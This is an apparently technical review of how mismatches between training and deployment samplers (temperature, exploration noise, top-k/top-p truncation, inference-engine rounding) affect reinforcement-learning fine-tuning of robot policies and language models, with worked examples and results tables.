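The effect of noise also depends on the number of refinement steps. Before reinforcement learning, π0 with a single step succeeded 63.8% of the time without noise and 9.4% with it. With eight steps, the rates were 63.2% and 62.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the single-step drop to the error of the coarse SDE step, the same kind of error that PRECISE corrects in image generators.

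### Testing robots with the noise left on

By contrast, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, never evaluate with the deterministic sampler. They are working towards robots that keep learning after deployment. These robots would always run with exploration noise, so people would interact with the noisy policy.

They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a model with 450 million parameters, on seven long LIBERO tasks at once. They compared a fixed noise level of 0.25, a level learned by a small network, and a controller that raised the noise in situations that were unfamiliar or going badly. A task counted as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting value. The table gives results for three training runs of each method, pooled over the last five evaluations.

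| Noise in training | Success rate (%) | Collapsed tasks out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 32, 47, 51 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned, 0.10 to 0.24 | 32, 17, 26 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Controller, 0.12 to 0.42 | 59, 56, 59 | 0, 0, 0 |

No method improved on the 65% success rate the model had before reinforcement learning, but the controller preserved every task. The controller and fixed noise had only three runs each, so the difference in how many runs had a collapse is not statistically significant.

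The evaluation matches the deployed policy less closely than the stated reason suggests. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu tested every model at a noise level of 0.25, but only the fixed-noise runs were trained at that level. The controller's noise level averaged about 0.24 but varied by task. In the two runs with usable logs, it averaged about 0.18 on the three tasks that were easiest at the start and 0.27 to 0.29 on the three hardest. A robot that kept its controller after deployment would therefore move with less noise than in the test on the easy tasks and more on the hard ones.

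The poor results for learned noise seem to conflict with the success of Flow-Noise, but Yardımcı and Çoğurcu did not test Flow-Noise itself. They used a different model and a smaller training budget, and they evaluated the policy with the noise on. Turning the noise off might restore performance on some of the collapsed tasks, or the policy might have lost the ability to do them. They have released most of the trained checkpoints, so others can find out by running the same weights with the deterministic sampler.

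## Language models served at a temperature they were not trained at

Changing the sampler is easier for a language model than for a robot, because a developer can set the temperature with every request. Research teams often generate rollouts at temperature 1 or slightly above, then test the finished model at about 0.6. With the weights fixed, if one token was three times as probable as another in training, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 makes it about six times as probable, and lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 makes it nine times as probable.

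### What developers recommend

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3 in "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering. It also tells users not to use greedy decoding, which can degrade performance and cause endless repetitions. NVIDIA lists benchmark scores for the newer Qwen3.5-397B at the same recommended setting. For Qwen3.6-27B, the model card as reproduced by the vendor Interfaze recommends 1.0 for general thinking tasks and 0.6 only for precise coding.

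DeepSeek also recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its V4 Pro model, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* and a copy of the model card published by the hosting company FriendliAI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 for every Gemini 3 model.

| Model and use | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking mode | 0.6 | 0.95 |
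| Qwen3.5-397B, thinking mode | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking mode, general tasks | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking mode, precise coding | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, agents | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, other uses | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.0 | – |

Google warns that setting Gemini 3's temperature below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning, because the model's reasoning is optimised for the default setting. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach points out that some newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, ignore the temperature a developer sends.

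Recommendations do not always determine which sampler people use. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for another Qwen3.6 model gives two different sets of truncation settings for the same kind of task. The move towards 1.0 reduces the mismatch only for models trained near 1.0, and a recommended serving temperature does not prove what the training temperature was.

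### What a lower temperature does to a learned preference

Many training runs for language models use the same objective as the image generators: reward minus a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the one that training started from. The best distribution over answers y with reward r(y) therefore has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

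with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*.

Suppose a sampler could apply a temperature T to whole answers, raising the probability of each one to the power 1/T and rescaling. The result would be

$$\pi^*_T(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\;e^{r(y)/(\beta T)}.$$

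Halving the temperature doubles the weight on the reward, as training with half the penalty would. But it also squares the reference model's probabilities, which strengthens the tendencies that training was meant to change.

Either effect can outweigh the other. Suppose the reference model has only two possible responses, a right answer with probability 10% and a wrong one with probability 90%. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The table shows the probability of the right answer for two values of the reward factor e^(1/β).

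| | Reward factor 5 | Reward factor 20 |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| After training, sampled at T = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Trained with half the penalty | 0.74 | 0.98 |

With a factor of 5, training more than triples the probability of the right answer, but the wrong answer is still more likely, so lowering the temperature undoes part of the improvement. With a factor of 20, the right answer becomes the more likely one, and lowering the temperature raises its probability further. If the right answer were a refusal of a harmful request, a model trained with the factor of 5 would refuse less often at the lower temperature than at the training temperature.

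The formula describes the optimum, which real training runs may not reach. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.0001, for which the reward factor would be e^10,000. At that optimum, almost every answer would earn the maximum reward, and lowering the temperature could only change which of the best answers the model gave. If a lower temperature makes such a model more accurate, training has stopped well short of the optimum.

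### Tempering tokens instead of answers

Samplers apply the temperature to each token, which gives a different distribution over answers than applying it to whole answers. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. A leads to ten equally likely endings, half of them correct, and B leads to a single correct ending. The table gives the expected reward, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

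| Temperature | Applied to each token | Applied to whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Limit of zero | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At a token-level temperature of 0.5, the odds of A against B go from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.36 : 0.16, so the model chooses A 69% of the time. Greedy decoding always chooses A and is correct half the time if it breaks the tie between the ten endings at random. Tempering whole answers instead favours B, because each complete answer that begins with A has a probability of only 0.06, against 0.4 for the answer that begins with B.

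In general, tempering whole answers gives an opening token a the weight

$$p(a)^{1/T}\sum_{\text{endings}}p(\text{ending}\mid a)^{1/T},$$

while the usual sampler leaves out the sum. At T = 0.5 the sum is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Computing it for a real model would require adding up every possible continuation, which is why samplers work token by token.

Whole-answer tempering can also do worse than token-level tempering. If B's only ending were wrong and all ten of A's were right, the expected reward at temperature 1 would be 0.60. At T = 0.5 it would rise to 0.69 with token-level tempering but fall to 0.18 with whole-answer tempering. This method puts a correct solution at a disadvantage when the model can word it in many ways but always words the wrong answer the same way.

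The expected reward can therefore fall at a lower temperature even when the reward has made the best single answer the most probable one.

### Experiments with the training temperature

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model at three temperatures, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The model had already learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They tested every version at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

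| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The version trained at the test temperature scored lowest of the three on every test. On AIME 2025, training at the test temperature of 0.6 added 4.0 points, while training at 1.0 added 8.3. Evidently, the model's learning at the higher temperature carried over to the lower one, and the benefit of wider exploration outweighed any loss from the mismatch. Similarly, in simulated robots, training with an intermediate amount of noise produced the controller that performed best without noise.

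The 0.1-point difference between temperatures 0.85 and 1.0 on AIME 2025 is negligible. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score averaged over 64 answers per problem at 0.7 points. That figure includes random variation in the answers but not differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps on the programming tests are also uncertain.

They explain the results by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, which is zero when one token has all the probability. At a training temperature of 0.6, entropy started at about 0.15 and stayed below 0.2, so the rollouts offered few alternatives to learn from. At 1.0, entropy started at about 0.4 and fell to 0.22, and early rewards were 3–4% lower than at 0.85. At 0.85, entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.38. Their rule of thumb is to choose a training temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3.

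Judging by these numbers, training at 1.0 also seems to have done part of the sharpening that a lower serving temperature would otherwise do. After training, the model sampled at 1.0 was about as certain as the original model sampled at a temperature between 0.6 and 0.85. Training at 0.85 left the model less certain than it began.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models only at temperature 0.6, so their experiment does not measure the deployment gap after reinforcement learning. They tested the original model at all three temperatures. On AIME 2025 it scored 48.4 at 0.6, 46.3 at 0.85 and 45.4 at 1.0, while its scores on the other tests varied by less than a point. It is unknown whether the version trained at 1.0 would also lose three points when sampled at 1.0 rather than 0.6. Testing each trained version at each temperature, nine combinations in all, would separate the effect of training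 temperature from the effect of sampling temperature.

*Scaling Up RL* describes a larger mismatch, in which the team trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on rollouts at temperature 1.2 and tested it at 0.6. The trained model still improved on the original by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in a box, as mathematics problems usually require, and training taught it to use the requested tags instead.

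The team also compared rollout temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, both early and late in training. Early on, the reward and the AIME 2024 score both fell at 0.6. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better late in training, when the model was already strong and one might expect exploration to matter less. They caution that the result may depend on the model.

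As in cliff walking, rewards during training could have misled a developer. A developer who stopped the comparison early would have kept the run at temperature 0.6.

Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made an even larger change in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.0 or 1.2 and measured its average accuracy on AIME at 0.2. Going from 1.2 to 0.2 raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the sixth power.

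| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
| Higher temperature for uncertain tokens only | 23.5 | 11.5 |

In the last row, the sampler used a higher temperature where the model's entropy was high and a lower one elsewhere. This lets the model try different lines of reasoning without adding errors to steps it already gets right. This method gave the best average accuracy, but the model solved 40.5% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts at temperature 0.6, compared with 51.7% when trained at temperature 1.0.

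Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, could train stably only with rollouts at 1.0. They attributed the instability at other temperatures to a mismatch with their update rule. They worked with the same family of distilled models as *Scaling Up RL*, so a temperature of 1.2 is not harmful in itself. Zhuang and colleagues tested this explanation with their token-dependent temperatures. Training was more stable and the results were better when the update used the rollout temperatures instead of a fixed one.

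### Looping at low temperature

Accuracy at temperature 0.6 is a poor guide to behaviour closer to zero, where reasoning models often repeat the same text until they reach the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this repetition in nine open models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They generated 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if any string of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times. The table gives the share of looping answers under greedy decoding (temperature 0).

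| Model | Looping answers (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45 |

Looping became less common as the temperature rose. Within each family, smaller models looped more, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of answers to the hardest problems and 13% of answers to the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it, which happened more often on easy problems.

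The OpenThinker3 models learned from answers written by QwQ-32B. A student that exactly matched its teacher's distribution would loop no more often than the teacher, but the smaller student looped in 30% of answers, compared with 4% for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping, and they propose two ways such errors could produce loops.

The first involves a step that is hard to learn. Suppose the training data make progress 70% of the time and return to an earlier point 30% of the time. The correct next step depends on the problem, and the student cannot tell it apart from four alternatives, so it fits the data best by splitting the 70% equally among the five options, at 14% each. Returning is easy to learn and keeps its full 30%, so greedy decoding always goes back. The student goes back 48% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and only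 30% at temperature 1. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

To test the idea, they trained a small transformer on paths through a graph. A start node leads to a root with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one branch. The model sees the list of connections in scrambled order and must write a walk to the goal. The training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and return to the start with probability 0.3. The hard step is choosing a branch at the root, because no other node offers a choice between branches.

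Under greedy decoding, the model kept moving between the start and the root, much like the greedy agent in the corridor with a reversed cell. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. A higher temperature broke the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the training walks never included a wrong branch and the model usually returned to the same branch after each restart. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose the correct one, and the loops almost disappeared.

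In another version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch and started again. Accuracy was close to zero with greedy decoding, while at temperature 1 the model reached the goal 72% of the time. But its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly.

The other mechanism does not require a hard step. Each training walk takes one of the five branches with equal probability, follows it to its end and starts again if the goal is not there. The trained model gives each branch a probability close to the correct 20%, but its small errors tend to persist from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding often keeps choosing the same slightly too probable branch. The most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits.

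The persistence must come partly from what the network learned, because the second most probable option also stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never chooses that option, so the model could not have been copying an earlier choice of it.

| Cause of looping | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, T = 1 | Length, T = 1 | Length for a perfect learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard step, with wrong branches in training | near 0% | 72% | 67.4 | 24.6 |
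| Small errors that persist | 44% | about 99% | 29.6 | 29.9 |

Random sampling almost completely corrects the small errors, because the probabilities are already nearly right and sampling soon tries every branch. It cannot make up for a hard step in the same way, because the model still gives the correct choice too little probability. Real models seem to have the same limitation. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped, but their answers were still longer than their teacher's.

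Pipis and colleagues also examined one AIME problem. They cut off an answer by the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, just before its final loop, and had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each continuation contained an insight needed for the solution. At a temperature of 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, 8 of the student's did, compared with 32 of the teacher's. The higher temperature gave the student more chances to escape the loop, but it still found an insight only a quarter as often as the teacher. A single cut-off point cannot show how typical this is, and they acknowledge that several causes probably act together in real models.

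A loop can also become more likely to continue the longer it runs. When looping walks were added to the graph training data at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as the loop went on. Such a model may behave normally at first, then become steadily harder to get out of a loop.

### Why reinforcement learning may leave the loops in place

An algorithm can only penalise loops that occur in its rollouts. In the example with a 30% chance of going back, a model without memory sampled at temperature 1 would go back on 20 visits in a row about 3.5 times in 100 billion, while greedy decoding would do so every time. Rollouts at temperature 1 would therefore almost never contain the failure, and the training reward would not reflect it.

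The two Phi-4 models are consistent with this. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning, and it looped about as often as the original, at 45% compared with 43%. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models and the additional training was limited.

When repetition does appear in rollouts, developers can train against it. *Scaling Up RL* describes a training stage in which answers suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop. The team then penalised answers that did not end properly, and average answer length fell modestly.

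Changing the training data can also help. Pipis and colleagues altered the graph walks by lowering the probability of each already visited branch by 0.1. The model trained on these walks never revisited a branch under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time. For real models, they suggest adding short hints to the teacher's answers at the points hardest for the student, which would address the learning error. A developer whose users can choose the temperature still has to check for loops at the lowest temperatures available, because a model can pass every test at 1.0 and fail most of the same problems under greedy decoding.

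## Training on answers drawn with top-k or top-p truncation

Some developers also truncate the sampler during training, to keep very unlikely tokens out of the rollouts. Unless they correct for this, the update computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so it adjusts one policy using answers sampled from another. Training can then fail completely, even if truncation removes only about 1% of the probability at each token.

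### How a constant advantage can change the policy

GRPO and similar algorithms make a token more or less probable according to its answer's advantage, the reward minus a baseline such as the group's mean. If every answer has the same advantage c, the rewards give no reason to prefer one token to another. The expected update is then zero, provided the tokens come from the policy π that the update adjusts:

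$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = c\sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

Adding a constant to every advantage therefore makes no difference on average, and developers can choose whichever baseline makes the updates least noisy. With a different sampler μ, the terms no longer cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = -c\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\Vert\,\pi).$$

A positive constant reduces the KL divergence, which pulls the policy toward the sampler, and a negative constant pushes the policy away.

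Suppose a policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A top-k sampler with k = 2 draws A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time and C never. With c = 1 and a step size of 1, each update raises the drawn token's score by 1 and lowers every token's score by its probability. Drawing A changes the three scores by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and drawing B changes them by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, so C loses 0.1 either way. Under exact sampling, C would gain 0.9 on the one draw in ten that produced it, which would offset its losses.

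| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.898 |
| Top-k sampler | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.637 |
| Average change in score, c = 1 | +0.067 | +0.033 | −0.100 | – |
| Policy after that change | 0.616 | 0.298 | 0.087 | 0.872 |
| Policy after the opposite change, c = −1 | 0.583 | 0.302 | 0.115 | 0.924 |

With c = −1, C becomes more probable although no rollout has ever contained it.

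### The sign law

Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that the direction of the entropy change in this example holds generally. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.) They call a sampler sharper than the policy if the ratio μ(v)/π(v) never falls as token v becomes more probable, and flatter if the ratio never rises. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 are sharper, temperatures above 1 are flatter, and a temperature above 1 followed by truncation is neither.

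For a small step size η, a constant advantage c changes the entropy H by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]\approx-\eta\,c\,\delta,\qquad \delta=\sum_v(\mu_v-\pi_v)\,\pi_v(\log\pi_v+H).$$

By the theorem, δ is positive for every sharper sampler and negative for every flatter one, unless the policy is uniform or the sampler matches it. Under truncation, a positive constant therefore makes the policy more certain and a negative constant less certain. In the three-token example, δ is 0.026, which equals the drop in entropy from 0.898 to 0.872.

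The proof assumes that the scores at each point in an answer can be adjusted separately. A real network computes all of them from the same weights, so Wang and colleagues had to test whether the prediction still holds.

### Masking and failing unfinished answers

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so there might seem to be no constant to cause drift. But many training programs give every token equal weight, which makes a long answer count for more than a short one. The constant that matters is then the average advantage per token, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage:

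$$N=\frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i},$$

where L_i is the length of answer i and A_i its advantage.

Suppose a group has two correct answers of 600 tokens each, a wrong one of 800, and one cut off at the 2,000-token limit. A developer can fail the cut-off answer, giving it zero reward and training on it like any other wrong answer, or mask it, which here means counting it as zero in the group's mean but leaving it out of the update. The mean reward is 0.5 in both cases.

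| Treatment of the unfinished answer | Advantages | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Masked | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Failed, with a length-weighted mean as baseline | +0.7, +0.7, −0.3, −0.3 | 0 |

Failing the longest answer gives it a negative advantage. This makes N negative, which raises entropy under truncation. Masking the answer removes its negative advantage but keeps the lower baseline, so N becomes positive and entropy falls. If the developer dropped the answer before computing the mean, N would stay negative, at about −0.07.

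Setting N to zero doesn't remove all the drift. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains that the expected advantage varies within an answer. It is positive after a promising start, where the drift pulls the policy toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, where the drift pushes the policy away. In Wang and colleagues' runs, failed answers passed through points where the model was less certain and truncation had a larger effect. This made the pushes stronger than the pulls, so entropy rose even at N = 0.

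### Why importance ratios fail and renormalisation works

A common remedy for a mismatched sampler is to multiply each token's update by the importance ratio π(y)/μ(y). Under truncation, this ratio is the same for every token the sampler can draw, and equals the combined probability of the kept tokens. In the three-token example it is 0.9, so the correction shrinks the drift by 10% but doesn't change its direction. The sampler still never draws C, and reweighting A and B cannot make up for that. If the training program takes μ from the probabilities before truncation, which vLLM returns by default, the ratio is 1 and the correction has no effect.

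Exact ratios do correct for a change of temperature, because every token can still occur. But developers usually limit the size of the ratios. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that limited token-level ratios generally leave a bias when the baseline is the group's mean.

Renormalisation instead computes the updated policy's probabilities over the same set S of kept tokens:

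$$\log\pi_S(y)=\log\pi(y)-\log\pi(S).$$

In the example with c = 1, drawing A now changes the scores by +1/3, −1/3 and 0, and drawing B changes them by −2/3, +2/3 and 0. Since A is drawn twice as often, the average change is zero, so a constant advantage is again harmless, whatever the net advantage. For truncation, this gives the same update as Marek and Ryabinin's score centering, which subtracts the average gradient under the sampler from each token's gradient. For temperature, the equivalent is to use the rollout temperature in the update, a correction that Zhuang and colleagues tested.

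### Experiments with 2 and 9 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics problems for 15 updates, drawing answers with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. About 30% of answers reached the 2,048-token limit. The table gives the change in entropy per update, in thousandths of a nat.

| Sampling and update | Masked (N ≈ +0.30) | Failed, N set to 0 | Failed (N ≈ −0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
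| Truncated, no correction | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated, renormalised | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Sampling at temperature 1.2, which flattens the distribution, reversed the direction of both entropy changes, as predicted. Masking raised entropy by 21.5 and failing lowered it by 11.6. Under truncation, using exact importance ratios left 98% of the difference between masking and failing. Reusing each batch for four updates with clipped ratios made the difference seven times as large. In OLMo-3-7B, a model from another family, the effects had the same signs but were only about an eighth as large, so the theory predicts the direction of the drift better than its size.

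A push away from the sampler moves probability to the excluded tokens, so truncation removes more probability and the next push is stronger. In a simplified model of top-k sampling, the excluded probability x changes at a rate proportional to −c·x²(1 − x), so going from 1% to 2% excluded almost quadruples the rate. A pull toward the sampler shrinks x and slows as x falls. The table shows how damaging the drift can be in longer runs, giving average accuracy on held-out problems in percent, starting from about 45%.

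| Sampling and treatment | 25 updates | 50 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, failed | 28 | 0 | – |
| Truncated, failed, N set to 0 | 56 | 23 | 22 |
| Truncated, masked | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Truncated, failed, baseline cancels the drift | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Truncated, renormalised | 56 | 62 | 69 |
| Exact, failed, N set to 0 | 58 | 66 | 70 |

Setting the net advantage N to zero delayed the collapse by only 17 or 18 updates. A developer who stopped after 25 updates would have thought it worked as well as renormalisation. The baseline in the fourth row also accounts for how strongly truncation affects each answer, so that the opposing effects on entropy cancel at every update.

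The team started from a 9-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 20 uncorrected updates and trained it for 10 more, with four runs per method. They counted unfinished answers as failures and also penalised long finished ones. Accuracy was 78.7% at the start.

| Sampling in training | Update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | No correction | 75.3 |
| Truncated | N set to 0 | 83.5 |
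| Truncated | Renormalised | 84.2 |
| Exact | No correction | 84.0 |
| Exact | N set to 0 | 84.2 |

Under truncation, the two corrections scored 8.2 and 8.8 points higher than the uncorrected update (calculated before rounding). Under exact sampling, setting N to zero made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 updates, and their long runs suggest that the benefit of zero net advantage might not have lasted.

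### What training programs do

Training on a truncated policy predates current reasoning models. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes NLPO, an algorithm that renormalises the policy over a top-p set taken from a periodically updated copy of the model. Newer systems use mask replay, which stores the set of tokens the sampler kept at each step and applies it again in the update. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses this method, according to a technical summary by the blogger syhya (2025).

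Microsoft AI (2026) used the same method for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, whose rollouts used top-p 0.97. Without it, updating the excluded tokens could make training diverge within a few steps. Storing and transferring the masks adds overhead, and the masks get bigger as p increases. The company chose 0.97 to balance this overhead against exploration.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Promising Tokens for Large Language Models*, tested mask replay with top-k sampling on mathematics, coding and telecommunications problems. Mask replay raised average accuracy from 36.2% to 37.9% with GRPO, and from 36.4% to 37.3% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These gains are far smaller than those at 9 billion parameters, where the uncorrected run was getting worse. The conference version of the paper attributes the improvement over GRPO to using the same token set in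 sampling and updating, not to top-k sampling alone.

Wang and colleagues examined 19 training programs and found that 11 had no correction for truncation. Four corrected for it automatically, three had an optional correction that was off by default, and one did not allow truncation. Most of the programs sample without truncation by default, so the missing correction matters only if a developer changes the settings. One exception is ROLL, which samples at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and corrects for neither the temperature nor the truncation.

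They also collected 123 technical reports, papers and public training recipes. They excluded 18 from their estimate because they had searched for those specifically among users of programs that truncate by default. The other 105 divide as follows.

| Sampling during training | Reports |
|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | 5 |
| Truncated, corrected | 2 |
| Not truncated, temperature matched | 46 |
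| Temperature not applied in the update | 2 |
| Not disclosed | 50 |

In seven of the 55 papers that disclosed their sampler (13%), models were trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Most technical reports on large models are among the 50 papers that did not disclose it, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial systems.

### Which sampler to deploy

With renormalisation, the policy being trained is the truncated one, so the developer should deploy the model with the same temperature and truncation. In the 2-billion-parameter runs, the kept tokens had an average combined probability of 0.99. Without truncation, the model would sample an excluded token about once every 100 tokens, or about 20 times in a 2,000-token answer. Training never scored answers containing such choices, and a safety test run with truncation would not include any either.

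Training with exact sampling and deploying with truncation seems less risky than the reverse, because the training rollouts could contain every token that users might receive. Wang and colleagues tested all their 9-billion-parameter models with truncation, and the ones trained with exact sampling did as well as the one trained with renormalisation. They did not report accuracy without truncation, so the accuracy lost by removing it after renormalised training is unknown.

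Training on a truncated policy also limits what the model can learn. Pang and colleagues found that 99.2% of the tokens in worked solutions to school mathematics problems were among the 32 most probable for Qwen3-8B, and concluded that truncation does not cap performance. But at that rate, a 200-token solution contains an average of 1.6 tokens outside the top 32, so a sampler limited to the top 32 could rarely reproduce it word for word. The sampler may still reach the answer another way, since the model's own correct solutions used only its eight most probable tokens at each step.

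NVIDIA lists a recommended temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 for running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally, so the model also runs with truncation after training, though possibly at a different threshold than in training. People who run it on their own machines can turn truncation off.

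## Different software for generating answers and for updating the model

Even without truncation, the rollouts usually come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated, because separate programs generate the answers and update the model. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts quickly. A training engine such as FSDP or Megatron, which spreads the model and its gradients over many processors, then recalculates each token's probability and adjusts the weights. The two engines load the same weights but compute different probabilities, which is called training-inference mismatch. Below, μ is the inference engine's policy and π is the training engine's.

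### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit format that can store 2 and 3 but nothing in between. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because 2.5 rounds down.

Engines split long sums across processors and then add up the parts. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this splitting as the main source of the mismatch. An inference engine extends many answers one token at a time, while a training engine processes whole answers at once, so the fastest way to split the sums differs. The number of requests in a batch can also change the order of additions, so even a single engine may give the same text different probabilities at different times. The engines may also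 use different kernels, the low-level routines for operations such as multiplying matrices. Some developers widen the mismatch by quantising the inference engine's copy of the model, storing its numbers in fewer bits.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two engines on one sentence that Qwen3-8B generated greedily while solving an AIME problem: "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The engines nearly agreed on most tokens, but not on "that".

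| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| problem | −0.063 | 0.94 |
| states | −0.314 | 0.73 |
| colon and line break (training engine's first choice instead of "that") | −0.577 | 0.56 |
| there | −0.000 | 1.00 |
| exist | −0.038 | 0.96 |

The training engine assigned the colon a probability of 0.56, so "that", the inference engine's most likely token, had at most 0.44. Greedy decoding on the training engine would have produced "The problem states:" instead. In a smaller model, the average difference per token was also small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

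Mixture-of-experts models have the largest mismatches. In these models, a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. A rounding error can therefore swap one expert for another, which changes the input to every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the scores that the two engines gave to tokens. In a model without experts, the differences were as small as expected from rounding errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, most were equally small, but some were very large, and these became more common as the engines chose different experts in more layers.

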